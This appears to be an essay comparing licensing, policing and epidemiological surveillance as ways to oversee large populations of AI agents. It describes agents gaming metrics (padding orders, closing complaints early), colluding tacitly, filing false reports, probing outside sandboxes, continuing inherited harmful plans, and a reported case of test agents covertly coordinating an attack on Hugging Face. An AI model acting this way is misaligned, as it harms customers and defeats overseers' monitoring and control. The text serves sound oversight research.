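Each week between exams, an inspector reads 50 randomly chosen orders from that week. One payment to an unapproved account suspends the licence until somebody finds out why, and a run of poor purchases brings the next exam forward. The buyer must be able to order boxes by hand during a suspension, or managers will be under pressure to lift every suspension early. Most of this could run on the access systems companies already use for staff and software.

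### What licensing has done in cities

The evidence on licences for people is not very encouraging. *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, a 2015 White House report, reviewed the research on occupational licences, which in America come mostly from the states. Stricter licensing went with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies and with higher prices in 9 of 11.

*Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) compared the teeth of new Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser licensing rules for dentists. Recruits from the stricter states didn't have healthier teeth, although dental care there cost more. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied a website for hiring home repairers. Customers cared much more about prices and reviews than about whether a repairer had a licence. Stricter licensing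 rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers.

Licensing did better with midwives in the early twentieth century, when many had little training and a mistake could kill. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by around 7%.

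Agents vary in quality at least as much as those midwives did, and an outsider often can't tell a good one from a bad one. But the retailer can see within weeks whether the boxes were cheap and strong, much as customers of the repair website could read reviews. A licence adds little to that information. It is more useful against harm that is rare, serious and hard to notice, such as a payment to a fraudster or a leak of the contract archive.

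Research on restaurants tests inspection rather than licensing. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades to display, based on hygiene inspections. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The study became a standard argument for publishing inspection results.

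Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the 20% figure in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so admissions were going to fall anyway. When they applied the same method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they also found an "effect". The 20% figure therefore probably reflects the end of an outbreak. Evidence from New York City offers some support for the policy. In *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections* (2018), Firestone and Hedberg found that after the city introduced grades in 2010, salmonella infections fell by about 5% a year relative to the rest of the state, though other differences between the city and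 the state could have contributed.

Restaurant grades can also be poor measures of cleanliness. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. In New York, a good score did little to predict how clean the restaurant would be at the next inspection. The retailer can check its own exam for both faults if it records scores, not just whether each agent passed. If agents with high scores later make as many errors as agents that barely passed, the exam is measuring the wrong thing.

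Licences also tend to protect whoever already has one. In North Carolina, a licensing board made up mostly of practising dentists ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service they usually sold for less. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from antitrust law. The retailer would face a smaller version of this problem if the team behind the first cardboard agent wrote the exam for its replacement, or if the company that supplies the model graded it.

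The time needed for exams is a reason to license few agents. If examining one configuration takes one person a day, 400 configurations on 90-day licences would need about 1,600 days of work a year, or seven full-time examiners. Model changes would require further exams. A retailer that licensed every agent would soon look for ways to shorten the exam.

### The law in late 2026

No government appears to require licensing, or even registration, for agents in general. China has announced the broadest plans. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued guidelines in May. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate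 themselves. The authorities also plan a national platform that would give agents digital IDs.

Estonia is working on a voluntary register. The government's June plan covered agents acting for people, companies and other organizations. *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that by late October the plan had shrunk to one agent per person, with no companies at first. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration would not make an agent secure without authentication and signatures as strong as those on an ID card. The cabinet still approved the bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). Even if parliament passes it in that form, the retailer could not register its agents.

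In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July. It covers agents that act for users on large online platforms, and it is still before a Senate committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June draft from his office, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), uses the word "register", but the requirement works as a licence. Companies that provide agents would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use a platform's interface, and the FTC could remove them from the register for breaching duties to users. To guard against captured examiners, the draft would bar any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. Its weakness is that it does not make providers wait for the FTC's evaluation before their agents get access. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves and would have 180 days to evaluate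 them. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when a properly authenticated agent does something its user never authorized, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California must set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers.

Standards bodies can bind a company only when a law or contract adopts their standards. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, covers an organization's procedures, not any particular agent.

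The existing rules closest to the cardboard agent's licence come from finance. Under the European Union's MiFID II rules, an investment firm must tell its regulator that it trades by algorithm. The firm must also test each algorithm before use and after any substantial update, but it designs those tests itself.

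## The case for policing and penalties

A licensing exam can test only for misconduct that the examiners thought of. Suppose the retailer scores its cardboard agent partly on whether deliveries arrive on time, and the agent finds that suppliers ship large orders first. It starts ordering a fifth more boxes than the stores need. Each order goes to an approved supplier and costs less than $3,000, so the agent stays within its licence and the payment gateway lets the orders through. The retailer has a general rule against buying things it doesn't need, but it now has to enforce that rule after the fact, as the police and the courts would in a city.

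### From patrol to appeal

Most police work starts with a patrol or a complaint. Officers on patrol look for trouble that nobody has reported. The retailer's counterpart is a human or automated reviewer who reads a sample of what agents did that day. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends choosing some of these checks at random and others because a measurement looks odd. A complaint might come from a warehouse manager who has run out of room for boxes, or from another agent. A complaint is most useful if it names the agent, the order and the rule.

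An investigator then has to establish what happened and which agent did it. The evidence can be better than a detective's, because the retailer can log every message and purchase. The investigator can also rerun the case with one detail changed, as Idowu and colleagues suggest. If the agent orders the right number of boxes when the supplier ships everything the same day, delivery times probably caused the surplus.

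If there was a breach, a manager sets the penalty, such as a lower spending limit for a month. The buyer responsible for the agent should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the investigation. The buyer might explain, for example, that a store manager had told the agent to stock up for Christmas. Appeals are the least developed part of this model. The closest equivalent in the experiments below lets penalized agents regain good standing by behaving well, which is little help to an agent that did nothing wrong.

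### The arithmetic of deterrence

A penalty deters when the offender loses more to it, on average, than the offence brings in. If the offender gains g, keeps that gain even when caught, and faces a penalty F with probability p, the condition is p × F > g. Suppose a padded order earns the cardboard agent 10 points, reviewers catch one padded order in five, and the penalty is 100 points. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 100 = 20 points, which is more than the agent gains by padding. If reviewers caught only one in twenty, the expected penalty would be 5 points, and the retailer would have to raise F above 200 to deter padding.

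The probability p is usually lower than it looks, because somebody has to notice the offence, report it and prove it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, calculated the expected penalty for intimidation in a simulated town of ten agents. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if a report was proven, but the agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report were proven, the expected penalty would be about 69 points, less than the 80 gained. When proof depended on witnesses, it was only about 34.

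### What policing has done in cities

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity, but research on people generally finds that certainty matters more. Hawaii's HOPE programme, which began in 2004, jailed people on probation for a few days almost every time they failed a drug test or missed an appointment. In a randomized trial, police arrested 21% of HOPE participants for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of people on ordinary probation. A later trial with about 1,500 people in four other states found little difference in new arrests, so the original result may have owed much to how Hawaii ran the programme.

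Certainty is also hard to achieve. In New South Wales, according to figures that Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite, legal action begins within 90 days for about 30% of non-domestic assaults and 21% of thefts from a person. At 21%, a penalty must be nearly five times the gain to satisfy the formula.

Patrols seem to work better when police concentrate them. In 1972 Kansas City withdrew routine patrols from five police beats, at least doubled them in five others and left five unchanged. A year later, crime was about the same in all three groups. In 2009 Philadelphia identified 120 small areas with a lot of violent crime and sent foot patrols to 60 of them, chosen at random. After about 12 weeks, violent crime in those areas was 23% lower than in the other 60. The patrols prevented an estimated 90 violent offences there, but 37 appeared to move to nearby streets, for a net reduction of 53.

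Reading one log in a thousand from across the retailer is rather like the car patrols in Kansas City. The Philadelphia approach would be to read most of the logs from the few tasks where breaches keep occurring, and to check neighbouring tasks in case the breaches have moved there.

### How a penalty can reach an agent

A customer service agent that exists for eleven minutes will be gone before it can pay a fine, and a fine doesn't change a model that nobody is training. A penalty can affect an agent only through its training, through information it sees while working, or through its principal.

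Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested the training route. They trained small language models to please an automated grader that sometimes scored answers too high. Random audits replaced the grader's score with a better measure of quality and deducted a fine if the original score was much too high. The researchers kept the audit rate times the fine (p × F) constant while varying p from 2% to 20%, so the formula predicts equal deterrence. Frequent audits with small fines worked better, partly because a few enormous fines made training erratic. When 20% of answers were audited, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training 71% of the time. With rare audits and large fines, the figure was 67%, the same as with no audits. The models had only one to two billion parameters, far fewer than those that run most agents, so the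 result may not apply to larger models. A retailer that rents its models may also be unable to train them.

The retailer can still show an agent a score or a warning while the agent works. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the retailer should state the stakes in numbers. Models in that study chose between honest and misleading reports. When they saw the payoff for each report, they nearly always picked the most profitable one. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit rule, they chose the honest report much less often, even where honesty paid best.

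Penalties that work on people can also fail on agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and agents in a game where players pay tokens into a common fund. Letting players fine one another raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered the agents'.

The principal is often the easiest party to reach with a penalty. If the retailer charges surplus boxes to the buyer's budget, the buyer will remember it and can rewrite the agent's instructions, even if the agent itself can't respond to penalties. Courts already penalize the people behind companies in this way. Idowu and colleagues describe an Australian case in which two waste companies fixed prices. The court fined both companies and their former chief executives, and banned the executives from managing corporations for five years.

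### Two firms and a public rulebook

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) provides the best evidence that penalties can work on agents without retraining them. Its experiment used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms sold the same two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply. An agent ran each firm, with instructions to maximize its profit. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes between rounds.

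Such agents can collude without an explicit agreement. Each firm gradually abandons one product, leaving the other with a near monopoly on it. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far the firms exceeded the competitive level of specialization and market concentration. With the costs and demand from the earlier study they replicated, a competing firm would put about 64% of its output into its cheaper product. Putting more than about 84% into one product would be enough for a score of 4.

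The experiment compared three regimes. In the first, the agents had no rules about collusion. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. The third enforced its rules through a public graph of the states a firm could be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm began as "Active" and could move to "Warning", "Fined" and finally "Suspended", with other moves leading back to "Active". The program fixed the graph, the fines and the conditions for each move before the first round.

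In each round, a detector written in ordinary code rather than a language model checked the public market data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. If a measure crossed its threshold, the detector opened a case. Other code looked up the prescribed move, checked that the rules allowed it from the firm's current state, carried it out and added it to a permanent log. Each agent received a notice with both firms' status, any penalties it owed and advice on how to recover. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Two consecutive rounds of improvement earned a credit that could reduce the fine.

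The researchers ran each regime 90 times, 15 times for each of six pairings of models. The table gives the mean collusion score.

| Models running the two firms | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
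| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with a written ban and 5.6% with enforced rules. The ban had no reliable effect, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, collusion was worse with the ban. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings.

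The threat of a fine was evidently not enough by itself, since the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. The agents probably changed course because they received notices and lost money. It is hard to say which mattered more, because the notices also included instructions to diversify and no regime had notices without fines. The detector also used much the same measures as the final score, so the experiment would not have detected any harm those measures don't capture.

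A market with two firms is easy to police because there are only two suspects and an economist can calculate what honest competition would look like. The retailer has 100,000 purchasing agents and no formula for how many boxes they should order. The simulated market also had no contracts and no new competitors. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave tests with three or more firms, or with firms that can communicate, to future work.

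### An agent that penalties did not deter

The simulated town in *Guardrails Between Agents* is less encouraging. It reconstructs Emergence World, the simulation of AI-run towns, using a Grok model for every agent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues let agents report crimes from anywhere and penalized offenders as soon as a report was proven. Anchor, an agent instructed in its profile to create conflict, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

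The other nine agents may have been easier to deter. They committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses, and 11 when a signed record of every action could prove any genuine report. These numbers are small, and the agents' instructions also told them how likely proof was, so being told this may have mattered as much as the record itself.

Different goals probably explain the contrast with the Cournot market. The firms' agents had instructions to make money, and fines took money away. Anchor had instructions to cause conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Both sides of p × F > g therefore have to be measured in terms of the agent's goal. If the cardboard agent's instructions put punctual delivery above everything else, the retailer should rewrite them before trying fines.

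In the same town, a rule that blocked the tools for committing crimes prevented every crime in eight runs. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind that rule, and all three worked on its type system, so they have an interest in the result. However, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published the data. If the retailer can list harmful acts beforehand, blocking them is safer than punishing them.

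### Sanctions and leniency

Idowu and colleagues sort sanctions for agents by what the agent loses. A score penalty lowers its reward in training or its reputation on a platform. A capability sanction removes a resource, such as a tool, shared memory or a channel to other agents. A participation sanction limits whom it can deal with, from a probationary pool of low-value work to temporary removal and then a permanent ban. A score penalty works only if the agent responds to it, but the other two can stop even an agent like Anchor. However, a ban depends on recognizing the agent if somebody restarts it under a new name.

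Authorities that police price-fixing also offer leniency to offenders who come forward. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar policy for AI agents, in which the first to report a scheme and hand over its logs gets immunity and later ones get less leniency.

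Leniency works by raising p, the chance of being penalized. Suppose two agents each gain 10 points by colluding, the penalty is 100 points and reviewers detect 5% of such schemes. The expected penalty is 5 points, which is less than the gain. If each agent also faces a 10% chance that its partner will confess, the chance of being penalized rises to 14.5% and the expected penalty to 14.5 points, which is more than the gain.

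The scheme can go wrong if the reward for confessing is too generous, because agents could take turns colluding and reporting. It also depends on agents having something to confess. Two purchasing agents might each settle on a different supplier and stop competing for stock, with nothing in either agent's notes or reasoning that identifies this as collusion.

### Agents as informants

Most of what police know about crime comes from the public. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) applies an idea from counterinsurgency research. Insurgents hide among a much larger population, so governments depend on what civilians tell them. Civilians tell them more when the government provides security and useful services. A central monitor likewise can't watch every exchange in a large agent population, but the surrounding agents see many of them. Chassang proposes training agents to recognize misconduct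 by others, preserve the evidence and describe it concisely to people or other agents.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows what such training might add. Chassang quotes the reasoning of one agent that saw others breaking in and concluded that this was "clearly unethical. We won't." An informant would also have alerted somebody. The proposal is only an analogy so far, since Chassang's simulations concern agents that refuse to trade with selfish partners. Another weakness is that informants running on the same model as the offenders may fail to notice the same things.

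The simulated town suggests that agents will report more if reporting is easy. When they had to walk to a police station, they reported 43 of 267 crimes in the version that relied on witnesses. When they could report from anywhere, they reported 50 of 154. But offenders then committed 15 crimes against agents that had reported them. The retailer could show reporters' names to investigators but hide them from the agents they report.

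A court for agents would also need to discourage careless complaints. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a court for 18 trading agents. An agent loses 1 point for filing a complaint. If the court upholds it, the offender loses 5 points and the victim receives 3. If the complaint is false or invalid, the filer loses another 2. If every failed complaint counts as invalid, a filer gains points on average only when the chance of success is above 60%. This should deter frivolous complaints, but it would also deter a victim with a genuine case and weak evidence.

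### Over-deterrence and wrongful penalties

Penalties can discourage useful conduct as well as harmful conduct. If the retailer fines the cardboard agent for every surplus box, the agent may stop keeping spares and leave stores without boxes in December. Two agents that combine their orders to get a discount may appear to be colluding. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could become too cautious to cooperate, and point out that the line between cooperation and collusion depends on the setting.

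The usual reply is to start with mild, reversible penalties and require more evidence for harsh ones. The Cournot system did this, suspending firms only 12 times and rejecting 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. The retailer could count shortages as well as surpluses, so it would notice if its fines were making agents too cautious.

Punishing the wrong agent is a more serious problem. Several agents may cause harm together even though each acted reasonably, and even a complete log may not show which of them to blame. Replaying the case several times, with a different agent removed each time, can help. If it doesn't, the retailer can change the rules that produced the harm, or charge the cost to the principal, without blaming any one agent.

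Some agents will also make false accusations. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated a social media platform, competing chatbot services and a fishery, and made half the agents in each prone to misconduct. Some of these agents used models trained only on unrelated bad material, such as poor medical advice and insecure code. When any report got the accused agent removed, these agents filed false reports against competitors. On the social media platform and among the chatbots, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones.

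Checking each report with a small AI model improved the results in every setting. Removing agents whose reports failed the check was riskier, because it also penalized agents that had made honest mistakes. The most consistent method gave each reporter a reputation of (2 + v) / (3 + v + c), where v is its number of valid reports and c is a penalty that grows with each false one. A new agent starts at 2/3, just enough for one report to trigger a check. If its first false report adds 3 to c and its second adds 6, its reputation falls to 1/3 and then to 1/6, so the system soon ignores its reports unless other agents make the same complaint. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

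These safeguards depend on an honest judge. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also divided their town's agents among three organizations and let one of them run the platform and cheat. That organization upheld all 55 of its own false reports against the other organizations' agents and none of the 42 genuine complaints about its own agents. When each organization checked the records for itself, none of the false reports succeeded. Within one company, a log kept by an independent security team could serve the same purpose, as long as the purchasing department cannot edit the log or judge its own agents.

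## The case for public health surveillance

A customer service agent at the retailer notices that complaints marked "resolved" leave its queue sooner, so it starts marking them resolved before the customer has replied. It records the trick in shared notes, and other service agents copy it. Within a week, thousands of customers with broken kettles are waiting for answers that nobody is preparing. Policing would do little here, because the agent that wrote the note existed for eleven minutes, the others followed advice from a source they had reason to trust, and no single early closure did much harm.

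A health department would start by measuring what share of complaints agents close too early and whether that share is rising. Staff could then delete the note and reopen the complaints without finding out which agent wrote the note or why. Public health deals with rates and how problems spread, so staff don't have to identify a culprit or a motive. This is an advantage with agents because nobody can reliably establish what an agent intended.

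### Counting cases

Health officials begin with a case definition, a written rule for what counts as a case. In a measles outbreak, it might require a fever, a rash and either a positive test or contact with a known patient. The rule will miss some real cases, but if all officials apply it, they can compare this week's count with last week's. The retailer might count any complaint that an agent closes within an hour of sending its last message, without a reply from the customer. A program can apply that rule because it refers only to events in the log.

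The retailer could require its employees, agents and gateways to report every case, however minor, just as doctors must report measles. Each report would go to one small team and list the model version, the agent's instructions and the shared notes the agent had read. The team should have no power to punish, because buyers would soon stop reporting if each report reduced their purchasing budgets.

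Some cases go unreported because nobody notices them, so health departments also pick sentinel sites, such as clinics that test every patient with a cough. The retailer could similarly choose 200 of its 700,000 service agents each day, across different products and shifts, and have reviewers check everything they do.

Counting also makes use of tests that are too poor to convict anyone. Suppose an automated reviewer checks 100,000 closed complaints a day and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. On an ordinary day it raises about 1,000 flags, and chance alone would hardly ever move that figure by more than 100. If it raises 1,200 on Thursday, something has probably changed. Any one of those flags is still more likely to be wrong than right, so a fair manager could not penalize an agent for it, but the team has good reason to start looking. (Agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes,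 so the normal range would be wider in practice, and the team should take it from past weeks.)

### Following agents over time

A count of incidents means little without the size of the population. Twenty in a week would be alarming among 200 agents but negligible among a million. In March, *Model Medicine* (2026) called the epidemiology of AI models "largely conceptual". Some measurements now exist, and the most careful come from two epidemiologists at Washington University in St. Louis, Jiang and Colditz (2026). Their paper, *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, published in November, adapted the cohort study, in which researchers follow a defined group over time, record behaviour as it arises and see who later comes to harm. They based it on the Nurses' Health Study, which linked smoking to strokes among nearly 119,000 American nurses. Their version follows agents instead of nurses, treats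 each agent's model as the equivalent of genes, and measures time in completed tasks instead of years.

The first cohort had 200 agents, built on nine models, and each did the same 18 data analysis tasks. Jiang and Colditz told the agents which files a task needed, but neither encouraged nor forbade them to open others. Opening an unnecessary file in the task folder counted as "curiosity". Going outside the folder, for example by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked, counted as "probing". Fixed rules scored the logs without regard to intent, and a human reviewer agreed with the scores on all 50 tasks in a random sample.

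Agents probed in 18% of tasks, and 36% of agents probed at least once. An agent that had been curious earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of later probing, after adjustment for the model, the task and how far into the task it was. For an agent with a 10% chance of probing, this would correspond to a chance of about 18%. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid an estimated quarter of the probing. Curiosity fell with experience, from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the rest, but probing stayed at 17% to 19% throughout, so a retailer that saw the same pattern could not rely on experience to reduce probing.

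The second cohort, of 106 agents doing 20 tasks each, was used to study whether agents inspected their data before analysing it. They gave a wrong answer, or none, in 30% of tasks. Agents that had checked more often in earlier tasks did somewhat better on the next one, but if all of them had checked as often as the top quarter, this would have prevented only about 7% of the wrong or missing answers. Checking also declined, from 83% of the first ten tasks to 68% of the last ten.

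The frequencies are better established than the causes. The 95% confidence interval for curiosity's odds ratio is 1.08 to 3.55, so the true link could be very weak. Misunderstanding a task might lead an agent both to open extra files and to leave its folder, in which case hiding the files would not help. Researchers could test this by hiding them from half the agents, chosen at random, a kind of trial nobody could run with cigarettes. All the work also took place in a test environment, and Jiang and Colditz warn that deployed agents may behave differently.

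### The arithmetic of spread

Neither cohort measured whether one agent picks up a behaviour from another. Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number, R, which for agents is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes a behaviour. In its simplest form:

R = contacts per hour × chance of adoption × hours until stopped

Suppose an affected purchasing agent exchanges messages with 20 others an hour, and each contact has a 5% chance of passing on a bad habit. If the retailer stops each affected agent after half an hour, R is 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5. A hundred affected agents pass the habit to 50 more, those pass it to 25, and it dies out after about 200 cases. If stopping an agent takes five hours, R is 5. One case leads to 5, then 25, then 125, and seven rounds would reach nearly all of the 100,000 purchasing agents if growth did not slow as fewer unaffected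 agents remained. The number of new cases shrinks each round if the retailer stops agents in less than an hour and grows if it takes longer, because at one hour each case leads to one more.

The retailer can also make agents resistant. If R is 5 and 80% of agents are resistant, only one contact in five can pass the habit on, and R falls to 1. In general, the resistant share has to exceed 1 − 1/R for the habit to die out. This assumes the protection always works. If it works 90% of the time, 89% of agents need it. If it works 70% of the time, R stays at 1.5 even when every agent has it, so the retailer also has to reduce contacts or act faster.

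*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, September 2026), from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent, uses a more general version of this formula that allows for different kinds of agents. It separates three processes: "mutation", in which an agent goes wrong by itself; "contagion", in which others follow it; and "recovery", in which some return to safe behaviour. The distinction matters because most safety work is aimed at mutation. If each of the retailer's million agents makes ten decisions an hour, and one decision in a million goes wrong, ten agents an hour will go wrong by themselves. With R at 0.5, those ten become about twenty. With R at 5, even a tenfold improvement in the models would leave one agent an hour going wrong by itself, and any one of these could start a large outbreak.

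### Tracing, quarantine and vaccination

Contact tracing finds the agents that an affected agent may have influenced. *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (2026) points out that health workers who interview patients usually recover short, partial chains of contact. The retailer could do better if it logged every message, file and note that each agent read. A search of the log would then list every agent that had read the note about complaints.

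Tracing also shows whether the problem is spreading from agent to agent at all. In 1854 the physician John Snow linked a cluster of cholera deaths in London to one water pump. Keeping the neighbours apart would have done little good while they all drank from that pump. Similarly, if the affected agents have had no contact but all received the same faulty instructions on Tuesday, the retailer should correct the instructions.

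If they did have contact, quarantine can limit the damage. It applies to everyone exposed, including those who turn out to be fine, so it should be short and carry no stigma. The retailer could let exposed agents finish their own work but hold their outgoing messages and block changes to shared notes until a reviewer had checked them. It would have to quarantine the notes too, because a file can keep influencing new agents long after the agent that wrote it has stopped running.

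Vaccination makes agents resistant before exposure. A vaccine might be a line in the service agents' instructions, a program that rejects early closures, or further training for the model. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a design published in June, makes vaccination one part of a six-layer defence. The lowest layer is hardware that proves an agent's identity. Above it are barriers such as sandboxes, then fixed rules, then defences that the system develops in response to new attacks. The top two layers audit messages between agents and distribute successful vaccines to the whole population. Vaccines written as rules are easy to read and remove, but an attacker should find it harder to talk an agent out of a vaccine that adjusts the model itself.

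The design's best idea is to test each vaccine on harmless behaviour first. Shen and colleagues call the share of harmless actions that the vaccine blocks the "autoimmunity rate", and suggest a limit between 1% and 5%. That limit is much too high for a large population. If a million agents each took 100 harmless actions a day, a 1% rate would wrongly block a million of them daily.

Shen and colleagues also offer equations for how an attack and its vaccine would spread, but these need correcting because agents whose protection wears off leave the vaccinated group without joining another, and so disappear from the model. The paper proposes a design, and the team has not yet run large-scale experiments on how well the vaccines work or how often they misfire.

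### How readily agents follow one another

Wu and colleagues ran experiments on the chance of adoption. They wrote 20 scenarios in areas such as finance, medical communication and incident response, each with a harmful action and a safe alternative. In the first condition, the agent had a legitimate task. In the second, someone directly asked it to take the harmful action. In the third, it inherited a half-finished job in which another agent had already decided on the harmful action, and the only new message was "Continue". The table shows how often agents took the harmful action.

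| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Inherited job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Three of the four models were much more willing to continue another agent's harmful plan than to carry out the same plan on request. The fourth, Qwen, nearly always complied in both cases, with a difference of one scenario in 20. A company that tested its agents only on ordinary tasks would have seen almost nothing wrong with any of them.

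These percentages can't go directly into the formula for R, because a complete record of someone else's work influences an agent far more than an ordinary message does. When DeepSeek's model received only part of the record, it did no harm, though it mostly stalled or ran out of time instead of choosing the safe action. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 6 of 60 such runs, and in all six the part it received included a fully specified action. The retailer could therefore remove pending actions from any job that passes between agents and make the new agent request permission again.

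The experiment on whether agents would follow harmful records was small, with one run per scenario and condition. Zero harmful actions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. Wu and colleagues also produced the harmful records artificially, using a model with weakened refusals. In a separate test without agents, they showed that data could pass between two test environments that looked independent. They did not observe an outbreak or estimate R.

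The formula also treats every contact as equally persuasive. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how likely an agent was to agree with a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston when told how many of its ten peers accepted it. As that number grew, the likelihood followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply. For one plausible claim, an agent was as likely as not to agree once three expert peers did, but needed more than nine if the peers were unreliable. A behaviour that spreads like this would start more slowly than the formula predicts and then speed up as more agents adopted it.

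The spread of a belief among agents may also be hard to reverse. In simulated groups of 30 agents, a belief that every agent had adopted persisted after the researchers removed the pressure that created it. Deleting the note about complaints might therefore come too late if most agents had already copied it into their own notes. Agents instructed to be sceptical were immune, but they also rejected plausible claims however many peers accepted them, which would make them bad at working with others. The models were small, with three billion and seven billion parameters, and the experiments tested beliefs about the weather rather than actions.

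### An outbreak at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the closest thing to a documented outbreak among agents inside one organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, reconstructs it from OpenAI's records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and intended to keep them apart. On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up a message board in a software store that they could all reach. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. About 1,200 had taken part in the board by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

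Hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, more than two days after the first message, so a health department would have had that long to act. Isolated agents are expected to send each other no messages, so a simple count could have raised the alarm on the first evening, before anyone understood what the agents were planning. This argument relies on hindsight and assumes that somebody had thought to count messages in a software store.

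Contagion only partly explains the cheating. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Shutting the board would have reduced contact between these agents, but many would still have had the same reason to look for another way to cheat.

The investigators could trace contacts in more detail than any health department. They worked from about 1.2 million entries on the board and some 1,300 agent transcripts, and estimated that the agents in those transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The work took six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of AI use, and the AI agents that did most of the reading made errors. The expense was reasonable for understanding an outbreak, but the work would have been too slow to stop this one.

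### What wastewater monitoring has done in cities

Polio shows why health departments test sewage. Most infected people are never paralysed, so a system that counts paralysed patients can't detect silent spread. *Sporadic detection of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 using next-generation sequencing* explains that Canada's system has this limitation. After polio paralysed a young adult near New York City in 2022, *Wastewater Testing and Detection of Poliovirus Type 2* (Ryerson, Lang and colleagues, 2022) reported that the state's wastewater contained virus genetically linked to that case.

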